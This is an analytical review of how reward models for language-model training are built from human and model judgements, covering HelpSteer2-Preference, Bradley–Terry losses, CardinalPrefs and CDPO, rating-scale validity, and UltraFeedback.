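In October 2024, NVIDIA released comparisons of the HelpSteer2 answers. The people who had rated the answers each made these comparisons right after giving their ratings. Unlike in earlier datasets, the ratings and comparisons cover the same prompts and answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used them to test whether a reward model learns more from ratings or from comparisons.

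### How the raters compared the answers

After scoring both answers on the five aspects, a rater chose the better one and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The dataset stores these strengths as 1, 2 and 3. Raters could not declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Raters also explained each choice in writing.

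Three to five people judged most pairs. The team filtered the comparisons much as it had filtered the ratings, keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. It then averaged the three judgements and dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second, so all of the increase came from choosing which judgements to keep. The raw figure is close to the 0.465 for the first batch of helpfulness ratings. The scales differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they give little support to the argument that people are much more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them.

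Raters also used slightly different criteria for the two tasks. The comparison guidelines put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and favour the shorter answer when everything else is tied. Formatting is not one of the five rated aspects. Part of any difference between the ratings and the comparisons may therefore come from the criteria rather than from whether raters scored answers or compared them.

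### Three losses for comparisons

Every reward model in the experiment started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression models made two passes through the ratings. The Bradley–Terry models made one pass through the comparisons, because a second pass caused overfitting, and they needed a third of the computing time. The team tried three Bradley–Terry losses. If Δ is the preferred answer's lead, r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), and m is the recorded strength, the losses are

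$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The regular loss does not use the strength of the preference. The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts the strength from the preferred answer's lead, so a "much better" answer that leads by 3 points gets the same loss as a tie under the regular loss. The scaled loss, which Wang's team introduced, multiplies the regular loss by the strength, so a "much better" pair gets three times the weight of a "slightly better" pair.

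| Predicted lead Δ | Strength m | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the high margin loss in the third row could push the model away from a correct prediction, since the model already has the right order there. But on that pair the margin loss only widens a lead that is already in the right direction. The slopes of the losses, which set how hard a training step pushes the two scores apart, suggest a better explanation. Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 3 points below the other. The margin loss then pushes with a force of 0.98 if the preferred answer was slightly better and 1.00 if it was much better, so the strength of the preference makes almost no difference. The scaled loss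 pushes with forces of 0.95 and 2.86, respectively.

The scaled loss also changes what the model learns when judgements conflict. Suppose raters compare two kinds of answer across many similar pairs. Half the time they judge the first kind slightly better, and half the time they judge the second kind much better. The regular loss is lowest when the two kinds score the same, but the scaled loss is lowest when the second kind leads by log 3, or about 1.1 points. This treats "much better" as exactly three times "slightly better", a ratio that is assumed and was not measured by the raters. CardinalPrefs, the next case, measures strength in money instead.

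### RewardBench results

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five aspects | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
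| Scaled, started from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, after extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The two formats performed about equally when the comparisons included how strongly one answer was preferred. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the judgements.

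The best results came from training a model to predict helpfulness and then training it further on the comparisons with the scaled loss. The last row adds extrapolation, which moves the model's weights further in the direction they changed between those two stages. The reverse order, in which a regression model started from a Bradley–Terry model, scored 92.2. It did not help, probably because the regression model's first predictions ranged from about −35 to 5, while the ratings range from 0 to 4.

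The first two rows show that training on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness did not raise accuracy over training on helpfulness alone. This was despite the five-aspect model having an advantage, because the team chose its five weights on RewardBench itself, as with HelpSteer2. The weights they tried included using the helpfulness output alone, so learning the other four aspects did not noticeably improve the model's helpfulness predictions either.

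This may be because the raters chose mainly on helpfulness and correctness. A language model classified 77.5% of their written explanations as discussing helpfulness and 61.4% as discussing correctness, but only 30.3% as discussing coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. The helpfulness and correctness scores are closely correlated, so a model that predicts helpfulness already captures most of what decided the raters' choices.

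### How far to trust the differences

Most of the gaps in the table are too small to support a ranking. With RewardBench's 2,985 items, sampling error alone is about one point either way for a score near 93. The gap between two models is somewhat more certain than that because they answer the same items, but training also adds noise. After submitting the paper, the team removed 42 training prompts that shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt and retrained the model that had scored 93.7. The new model scored 93.3. If removing fewer than one prompt in 200 can move the score by 0.4, then the 0.3 gap between ratings and comparisons is a tie, and the 0.6 gap between one aspect and five is not evidence that the extra aspects do harm.

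The team also used RewardBench to select models. For each model, it tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions from each run, and reported the highest overall score. It chose another setting for the extrapolation step after trying nearly thirty values. The scaled loss's 1.2-point advantage over the other two losses is more believable than the later gains from 93.0 to 93.7 and 94.1.

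The starting model made a larger difference than the format. NVIDIA's earlier five-aspect regression model, built on Llama 3 70B and trained on the same ratings, scored 88.8, which is 3.6 points below the one built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

### What a comparison adds when the ratings are tied

The main argument for also collecting comparisons is that they can distinguish between answers with the same score. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Overall, the strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores.

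The 45.5% overstates how much new information the comparisons hold. Raters had to pick a winner, and if three raters with no preference choose at random between the two "slightly better" options, all three agree a quarter of the time. With four or five raters the chance is higher, because the team kept only the three most similar judgements. Some of the ties also come from rounding, since average scores of 2.7 and 3.3 both become 3. The guidelines also let raters break ties using criteria that the helpfulness scale does not mention, such as formatting and length.

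In a more direct test, the team turned the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used these instead of the real comparisons in the second stage of training. The score stayed near that of the helpfulness model (92.9), whereas the real comparisons raised it to 93.7. This fits the claim that comparisons add something, but the gap is again under a point.

### How often ratings and comparisons conflict

Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference compared each pair of answers just after scoring both, and most people would avoid contradicting themselves. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons separately in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated each answer from 1 to 7 and, in separate queries, compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The ratings cost $150 and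 the comparisons $600. People also judged a smaller set, including 500 pairs with both ratings and comparisons.

The researchers inferred a preference from each pair of ratings by checking which answer scored higher. They report that this preference conflicted with the direct comparison about 60% of the time, for both people and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their tables show that in most of these conflicts, one method gave a tie and the other favored an answer.

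| Verdicts from ratings and comparison | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tied in ratings, one answer preferred in comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| One answer rated higher, tied in comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Outright reversals therefore occur in far fewer than 60% of pairs, although they make up about a third of the human-judged pairs in which both methods named a winner. Much of the conflict may also be ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparison against the verdict of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, they found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the human column of the table the same way gives 63.1%, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person.

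The answers were also hard to rank, because they all came from one model and about 80% of them scored above the middle of the scale. Pairs with conflicting verdicts tended to be closer in quality than the rest. HelpSteer2's answers are more varied and its ratings are averaged, which should reduce conflict even if the raters had no wish to be consistent.

It is less clear what people weigh differently when they rate answers and when they compare them. *Peering Through Preferences* reports in its abstract that people gave dense answers higher ratings but preferred accuracy when comparing. In an example discussed in the paper, however, the people comparing answers favoured the denser one, while the raters marked it down.

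### The format of the test matters too

Bansal's team next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People then compared these selected answers with ones from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people judged by comparison, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the ratings model 39.2% and those picked by the comparison model 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the ratings model's picks gained 5 points over the ordinary answers and the comparison model's gained 4.3. The researchers conclude that each test favours the model trained on the same kind of judgement. With 553 instructions, however, the difference between 5 and 4.3 is noise, so the results show only that the comparison model's advantage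 disappeared when people judged by rating.

This matters for HelpSteer2-Preference because RewardBench is itself a comparison test, so it may favour reward models trained on comparisons.

### Policies trained on the comparisons

Wang's team also trained policies, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained some with DPO directly on the comparisons, using regular, margin and scaled versions of the loss, and others with PPO and REINFORCE, using the reward model that scored 94.1. They tested the policies on MT Bench and Arena Hard, as in the HelpSteer2 experiments, and on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length.

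| Policy | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Regular DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE gained far more than the other methods. The team attributes this to its leave-one-out baseline, which is more stable than PPO's learned critic. REINFORCE also sampled four answers per prompt, so it trained on four times as many as PPO at each step. The model's answers grew 27% longer with REINFORCE, but the large gain on length-corrected AlpacaEval suggests that length was not the main reason for the improvement.

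These results compare training algorithms. They can't separate the effect of ratings from that of comparisons, because the reward model used for PPO and REINFORCE was trained on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons. An appendix reports a closer test, in which PPO used NVIDIA's older five-aspect reward model. The resulting policy scored 8.71 on MT Bench, 38.2 on AlpacaEval and 49.3 on Arena Hard, all below the main PPO run. But the older reward model was built on the weaker Llama 3 70B, and its policy had one round of PPO instead of two, so the difference can't be credited to the comparisons.

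The appendix has a cleaner test, in which the team turned the helpfulness ratings into pairs and trained on them with DPO, using the regular loss and the same search for settings. The policy scored 8.61 on MT Bench, 32.6 on AlpacaEval and 47.7 on Arena Hard, against 8.66, 40.4 and 52.8 with real comparisons. These results favor collecting comparisons for DPO. The test is weaker evidence about ratings in general, because converting them to pairs discards the other four aspects and the absolute level of the scores.

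In both appendix tests, the gap almost disappears on MT Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer, but is large on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, where GPT-4 compares two answers. Bansal's team found the same pattern, although MT Bench may be too small to detect the difference.

### Filtering data with absolute scores

Wang and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning but regression models for filtering training data. Suppose a developer has ten answers to each of many prompts and wants to keep the good ones. If all ten answers to a difficult question are wrong, choosing the one that a Bradley–Terry model scores highest still keeps a wrong answer. With a regression model, the developer can reject all ten because their predicted helpfulness falls below a fixed threshold, such as 3.

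The team describes regression scores as well calibrated because they stay roughly between 0 and 4 and each level has a written meaning. The rewards of its best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. The bounded range alone does not show that people give an average of 3 to answers with a predicted score of 3, including on kinds of prompts that the training data lacks. Checking this would be a stricter test of calibration.

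Although the five-aspect model is slightly less accurate, a developer can use it to get answers that are correct but not verbose, a combination that a single helpfulness score cannot specify.

### HelpSteer3-Preference drops the aspect ratings

For its next dataset, released in March 2025, NVIDIA collected only comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 40,476 pairs, covering general requests, science and engineering, code, and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part. Judging the science questions required a relevant degree, and judging the code required software experience. Participants used the same three strengths of preference and wrote a short justification, but gave no aspect scores. The description of the dataset does not explain the change. A plausible reason is that the four extra aspects had taken work to collect and had not improved accuracy in the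 2024 results.

NVIDIA kept the scaled loss but stopped using RewardBench, which was nearly saturated and had clues to the right answer in some items, such as correct mathematical answers in one format and wrong ones in another. The reward model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored 70.7% on RM-Bench. When the worse answer was longer or had more formatting, the model chose the better one 48.0% of the time, slightly below chance. A newer Llama model trained on the same 2024 comparisons scored 64.5% on those items, so the data were not the only cause of the low score.

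### Helpfulness ratings return in the 2026 reward models

NVIDIA has since brought back ratings of single answers, but not of the five aspects. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving scores. Given two answers, it describes their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA says it moved away from Bradley–Terry models because generative ones generalise better and are harder for the policy to exploit.

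During policy training, the ranking score matters only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. If both answers receive a 4 and the ranking score is s, their rewards become

$$4 + (3.5 - s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4 + (s - 3.5)$$

A ranking score of 3, a slight preference for the first answer, therefore gives the first answer 4.5 and the second 3.5. Ratings supply the reward and comparisons break ties, which fits the 45.5% figure. Comparing every pair of the 16 answers to a prompt would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16. Each answer's reward is the average of its scores from two comparisons. The reward now has a separate term for length, which is counted rather than taken from a verbosity rating. With this term, verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

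*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of output but compares all pairs. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super, also gives two helpfulness scores and a ranking.

Newer reward models again rate named qualities, but more flexibly. In 2025 NVIDIA released Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle, which rates an answer on a principle that the user writes. *RLBFF* (2025) trained generative reward models that turn the probability of a "Yes" or "No" into a reward, and also trained a Bradley–Terry model on HelpSteer3-Preference. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses a reward model that can take several principles from a developer. In that case, the model scores both answers and ranks them on each principle, then makes an overall judgement. Only the overall scores are used to train the policy.

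NVIDIA uses principles so that, after each round of training, developers can target a weakness in the policy by changing the principles, without training a new reward model. The reward model also determines how its judgements on the separate principles are combined, whereas HelpSteer2 used a weighted sum that anyone could inspect.

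## CardinalPrefs: asking how much better one answer is

NVIDIA's scaled loss relies on assumed strengths of preference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that training needs the true strengths, and that developers have to ask people for them. They use "ordinal" for a record of which answer won and "cardinal" for a record of how much better it was. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgements in which a rater stated how much the better answer would be worth, either in money or relative to a reference improvement.

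### Two people who agree on every comparison

Suppose two language models give different answers to only two prompts. On the first, model A gives the right dose of a medicine and model B gives a wrong one. On the second, model B writes a better birthday poem. A nurse and a greeting-card writer both prefer A's dose and B's poem, so they give identical comparisons. They may still prefer different models overall, as these invented values show.

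| | Value of the right dose | Value of the better poem | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10 | 1 | A, by 9 |
| Card writer | 1 | 3 | B, by 2 |

A training method that receives only the comparisons gets the same data from both people and must return the same model, which is wrong for one of them. This is the whole proof of Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. In symbols, let ≿ be a preference over whole models, F the set of models that training can reach, and D the record of which answer is preferred in each compared pair. A training method f takes D and F and returns a model from F. The theorem states that no f satisfies

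$$f(D_{\succsim},\mathcal{F}) \succsim \pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \mathcal{F}$$

for every possible F and every possible preference ≿. More comparisons do not help, because the two people would agree on those as well.

The result matters only when training has to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another. If training could produce any possible model, it could produce one that gives the best answer to every prompt, and comparisons would be enough. In practice, the network's size and the KL penalty limit which models training can produce. As evidence of trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of those losses could have risen because the model generalised badly, without any gain elsewhere.

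The theory also shows what is missing from the comparisons. If a preference over models meets four standard axioms, it amounts to adding up a reward r(x, y) over prompts and answers, weighted by how likely the model is to give each answer. The preference fixes this reward up to

$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The offset b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, so the free offset in a Bradley–Terry reward model is not a problem here. But the multiplier a must be the same for every prompt, so a developer needs to know how large the gap on one prompt is relative to the gap on another.

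Adding up rewards assumes that a sum can describe people's preferences. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, point out that a small share of offensive output can make a system unusable, however good the rest is. People who judge this way violate independence, one of the four axioms, so no sum of separate rewards describes their preference.

### Why Bradley–Terry may not supply the strengths

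The theorem assumes that each comparison reports the preference without noise. Bradley–Terry relies on noise, because it infers a larger gap between two answers when people choose one more consistently. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that noisy comparisons can therefore contain more information than noiseless ones. With unlimited data and exactly the noise Bradley–Terry assumes, noisy comparisons reveal the sizes of the gaps, while noiseless ones give essentially only the order. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that repeated comparisons would recover one person's values in this way, but that pooling different people's choices breaks the guarantee.

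Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people choose an answer is a poor measure of how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry gives both choices about the same gap. The problem is that choices reveal only the gap divided by the noise on that prompt, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) state in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 0.2 and a gap of 100 with a noise scale of 20 both produce a 99.3% preference. Noise can also depend on how carefully people read, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that uneven attention can make the Bradley–Terry result wrong even with unlimited data.

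Whitfill and Slocum raise two further objections, which are weaker. They note that preference datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, which cannot show how often raters prefer one answer to the other. But a reward model can learn something about strength of preference from many similar pairs. They also report that the amounts their raters gave have a more peaked distribution, with thinner tails, than the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry. That curve, however, describes the noise in repeated choices about one pair. Bradley–Terry does not restrict how the gap between answers varies from pair to pair, so the raters' distribution cannot refute it.

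### Asking for a price

Their remedy is to ask for the rater's willingness to pay, a standard tool in economics. The instructions define it as the most the rater would happily spend to get the better answer. At any higher price, the rater would rather keep the money and take the worse one. Let w be the amount a rater would pay to move from answer y to answer y′. The reward model then learns to match the amounts by squared error:

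$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2\Big]$$

Replacing each reward with DPO's expression for it gives cardinal DPO, or CDPO, which trains the policy directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - w\right)^2\right]$$

For example, one pair might have a stated amount of 5 and another 0.1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the predicted gap is zero for both pairs. The gradient of DPO's loss with respect to the predicted gap then has size 0.5 for both pairs, while CDPO's has size 10 for the first and 0.2 for the second. CDPO also stops widening a gap once it reaches the stated amount and narrows it if it grows larger, whereas DPO always rewards a wider gap.

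This reward model can set priorities between prompts, but like a Bradley–Terry model, it learns only the differences between answers' scores, so its scores cannot be used to filter data by a fixed threshold.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the average of this reward yields the most preferred reachable model. The proof requires enough data to cover every prompt and every pair of answers, and it assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater. It also assumes that the stated amounts are the true values of one person, the developer, although they actually come from several raters with their own tastes.

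### The judgements behind the dataset

The prompts and answers come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The five raters were undergraduates and freelancers with rating experience. They reported that saying how much better one answer was took 6–10% longer per item than just choosing the better one, which is a small increase if the amounts are useful.

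Each training example has one rater. On a small separate set, raters agreed about 67% of the time. That figure appears to measure agreement on which answer was better, and agreement on how much better could well be lower. In the dataset, some raters named sums of money, while others scored each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. To put everyone on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's numbers by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how freely people name large sums, but it also removes any real differences in how much they care.

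The raters' payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review to argue that hypothetical and real payments usually do not differ much. Economists also have ways to check stated payments without knowing the true value. Support should fall as the price rises, and people should pay at least as much for more of the same good. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies such checks to language models asked to vote on a tax for a watershed. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the price test, voting yes in all 600 first-round trials, even at $3,000 a year. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 responded to price. Similar checks would suit CardinalPrefs. For example, raters should offer more for an answer that fixes two errors than for one that fixes only the worse of them.

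The paper's quality checks are less demanding. One is a pair of randomly drawn examples, one with a high amount and one with a low amount. In the high example (6.34), the rejected answer to a question about data structures is "#NAME?", the error a spreadsheet shows when it cannot read a formula. The original answer was probably lost in processing. If the rater saw that error, the high amount reflects a technical fault rather than a serious mistake by a chatbot.

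In the other check, on held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than DPO's. But CDPO is trained to minimize this same error, while DPO's training doesn't use the scale of the amounts. Even meaningless amounts would give CDPO an advantage, because it would learn their typical size. A fairer test would compare how well the two methods predict the order of the amounts.

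### Three experiments

In the first experiment, which tests the theory most directly, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could judge each model as a whole. Raters compared the answers, gave amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each used a rater's judgements to choose a mixture of the two models. A choice counted as correct if it gave more weight to the model the rater preferred.

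CDPO was right in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. They disagreed in only 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. These add up to more than 48 because either choice counts as right when the rater has no preference, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that comparisons lack. It also shows that comparisons alone usually led to the right model. Two features of the design favour CDPO. The same person gave the amounts and the overall verdict, and may have reached the verdict by adding up the amounts. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

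The second experiment used simulated judgements and ordinary chatbot training. A reward model from the Skywork series, fine-tuned on CardinalPrefs, simulated human preference by scoring pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. CDPO received the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO received only which answer scored higher. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the same reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000.

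Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would win even with a tenth as much data, but the ratio they report is closer to a seventh, and it holds for strengths without noise. The "ground truth" is also a learned model with its own errors, and CDPO was trained on the same scores later used to evaluate it. The experiment shows that CDPO makes good use of exact strengths, but not whether people can supply strengths of that quality.

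The third experiment repeated the training with the human judgements. The first five rows give the percentage of held-out pairs that each trained policy ranked correctly, and the last row gives its win rate against GPT-4.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
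| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO ranks important pairs better and style pairs worse, which fits the theory. But the gains are small, and both policies rank pairs barely better than chance overall. Arena Hard has 500 prompts, so the difference there is about ten wins. The two style figures equal 6/9 and 5/9, so that group may be very small and the large gap may mean little.

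The results also depend heavily on β, the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranks 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%. With β at 0.25, both fall to 34.0%, well below chance. CDPO never does worse than DPO on these measures, but the differences between settings are much larger than most gaps in the table. Each run took about five hours on one GPU, so it would have been feasible to repeat the experiment several times to see how much of the difference was luck.

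### Can ratings from 0 to 4 be added and averaged?

Aspect ratings record more than a winner, but Whitfill and Slocum do not use the theorem to argue for them. They say that Likert scales, which offer a few fixed steps such as 1 to 5, lack the necessary property because a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. This condition is stricter than their mathematics requires. The reward can have any offset on each prompt, so ratios between scores do not matter, but a one-point step must always have the same value, both along the scale and from prompt to prompt.

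HelpSteer2's weighted sum relies on this assumption. With a weight of 0.80 on correctness, a drop from 4 to 3 lowers the total by 0.80 whether the answer omits a detail about a pop song or a warning about a medicine. The five scores can show that an answer is less correct, but not that omitting the warning matters more. The nurse and the card writer could give identical aspect ratings and still want different models.

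Ethayarajh and Jurafsky examined a related practice, averaging Likert scores to compare text-generating systems. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps between scores as equal, and only one gave a reason. Rescaling every rater's scores to the same mean and spread does not fix this, because one step can still be larger than another for the same rater.

Even when the steps on a rating scale are equal, rounding can make the worse system score higher. Suppose raters round an answer's true value up to the next whole number. One system always writes answers worth 3.0, so its average rating is 3. Another writes answers worth 2.1 and 3.1 equally often. Its answers are worth 2.6 on average, but they receive ratings of 3 and 4, which average 3.5. On such a scale, this can happen only when the true averages are less than one point apart, but gaps that small are typical when a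 developer compares two versions of one model.

Averaging ratings across people also requires raters to agree on what the best and worst possible answers are, because one rater may use mainly the top of the scale and another mainly the bottom. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale with an example of each extreme. HelpSteer2's written description of every level partly helps raters agree, but it does not make the steps between levels equal. For open-ended writing, where no single answer is best, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky would instead ask people how likely they are to prefer one whole system to another. In their test on stories written by GPT-3 models and by people, this method recovered all five of the expected preferences, while averaged five-point ratings recovered two.

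Adding aspect ratings together is therefore only an approximation, which has to be justified by its results. The fact that the ratings are numbers does not by itself exempt them from the theorem.

### Recovering strength without stated payments

Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons can reveal how strong a preference is if people choose between lotteries, which offer different chances of getting each outcome. For instance, a rater could say whether they would take a 10% chance of fixing the dose over a guaranteed improvement to the poem. Such choices determine the reward up to its scale and some changes that do not affect the choices. The theorem thus rules out relying on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but not every use of ordinal judgements.

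In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024), raters chose the better of two prompt-and-answer pairs, even when the prompts differed. If raters rank both poems below the answer with the right dose and above the one with the wrong dose, the medical answers must differ more in quality than the poems do. Policies trained on such judgements beat DPO by 5.2% in win rate on summaries and 3.3% on dialogue.

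Ranking the gaps by size can even be enough, without putting a number on any of them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 1955 result that if people can say which of any two differences is larger, and their values form a sufficiently rich and consistent scale, the order of the differences fixes the values up to scale and offset. The method sorts comparisons by a sign of how strong each preference is and trains the reward model to put its predicted gaps in the same order.

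In their tests on human judgements of chatbot answers, sorting by the raters' own labels ("slight" or "clear") raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Sorting by how many of four raters agreed raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement has the same flaw that Whitfill and Slocum found in choice frequencies, since everyone can agree about a difference as trivial as a spelling mistake. RewardBench 2 would not reveal this flaw because it does not test trade-offs between prompts.

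Strength labels may partly reflect how sure a rater is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days. They chose the same side again in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better", but only 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". Giving strong preferences more weight could therefore improve training by reducing the influence of unreliable judgements alone, even if the labels are a poor measure of importance.

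In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep the usual labels but drop the assumption that the steps between them are equal. Their reward model learns the boundaries between labels from the data, so the gap needed for "much better" need not be three times the gap for "slightly better". The boundaries are still the same for every prompt. Their main version had the best RewardBench average in three of six combinations of dataset and starting model. With Llama and HelpSteer2 it scored 84.3, against 75.7 for the scaled loss, but with Mistral the scaled loss scored higher, 80.0 against 77.9.

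Money could also measure preferences between whole models, which is the level at which the problem in the theorem arises. *PRISM-X* (2026) asks people to bid for a weekly subscription to each of four chatbots they have just used. The study picks one chatbot at random and sets its price independently of the bid, so an honest bid is the participant's best choice. Such bids would let a developer check directly whether training with stated amounts, or with weighted aspect ratings, had produced a model that people value more, though they wouldn't show which answers to change.

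## UltraFeedback and Apertus 1.5: a language model gives the ratings

At least three people rated each answer in HelpSteer2, and NVIDIA discarded about half of their ratings. A language model can rate far more answers, and open models such as Zephyr, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 learned from data made this way. UltraFeedback established this method in 2023, using GPT-4 to score each answer on four aspects. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model from October 2026, uses the same four aspects, but its developers kept only one of them for the last stage of training on ratings.

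### UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17 for each prompt, wrote one answer each, which produced 255,864 answers. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer is as confident as it should be) and helpfulness. It saw all four answers to a prompt at once, along with a written description of each score, and gave a reason for every score. In a separate request for each answer, GPT-4 also wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

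Cui's team averaged the four aspect scores and used the averages to form 340,025 pairs of answers for training a reward model. A reward model trained on these pairs and human preference data agreed with people's choices 71.0% of the time across four test sets. Using the overall scores instead of the averages lowered agreement to 69.9%. About three-quarters of the difference came from one test set, where agreement fell from 65.2% to 62.0%. The team notes that GPT-4 saw the answers side by side only when it scored the aspects, so the advantage may come from seeing the answers together rather than from rating aspects separately.

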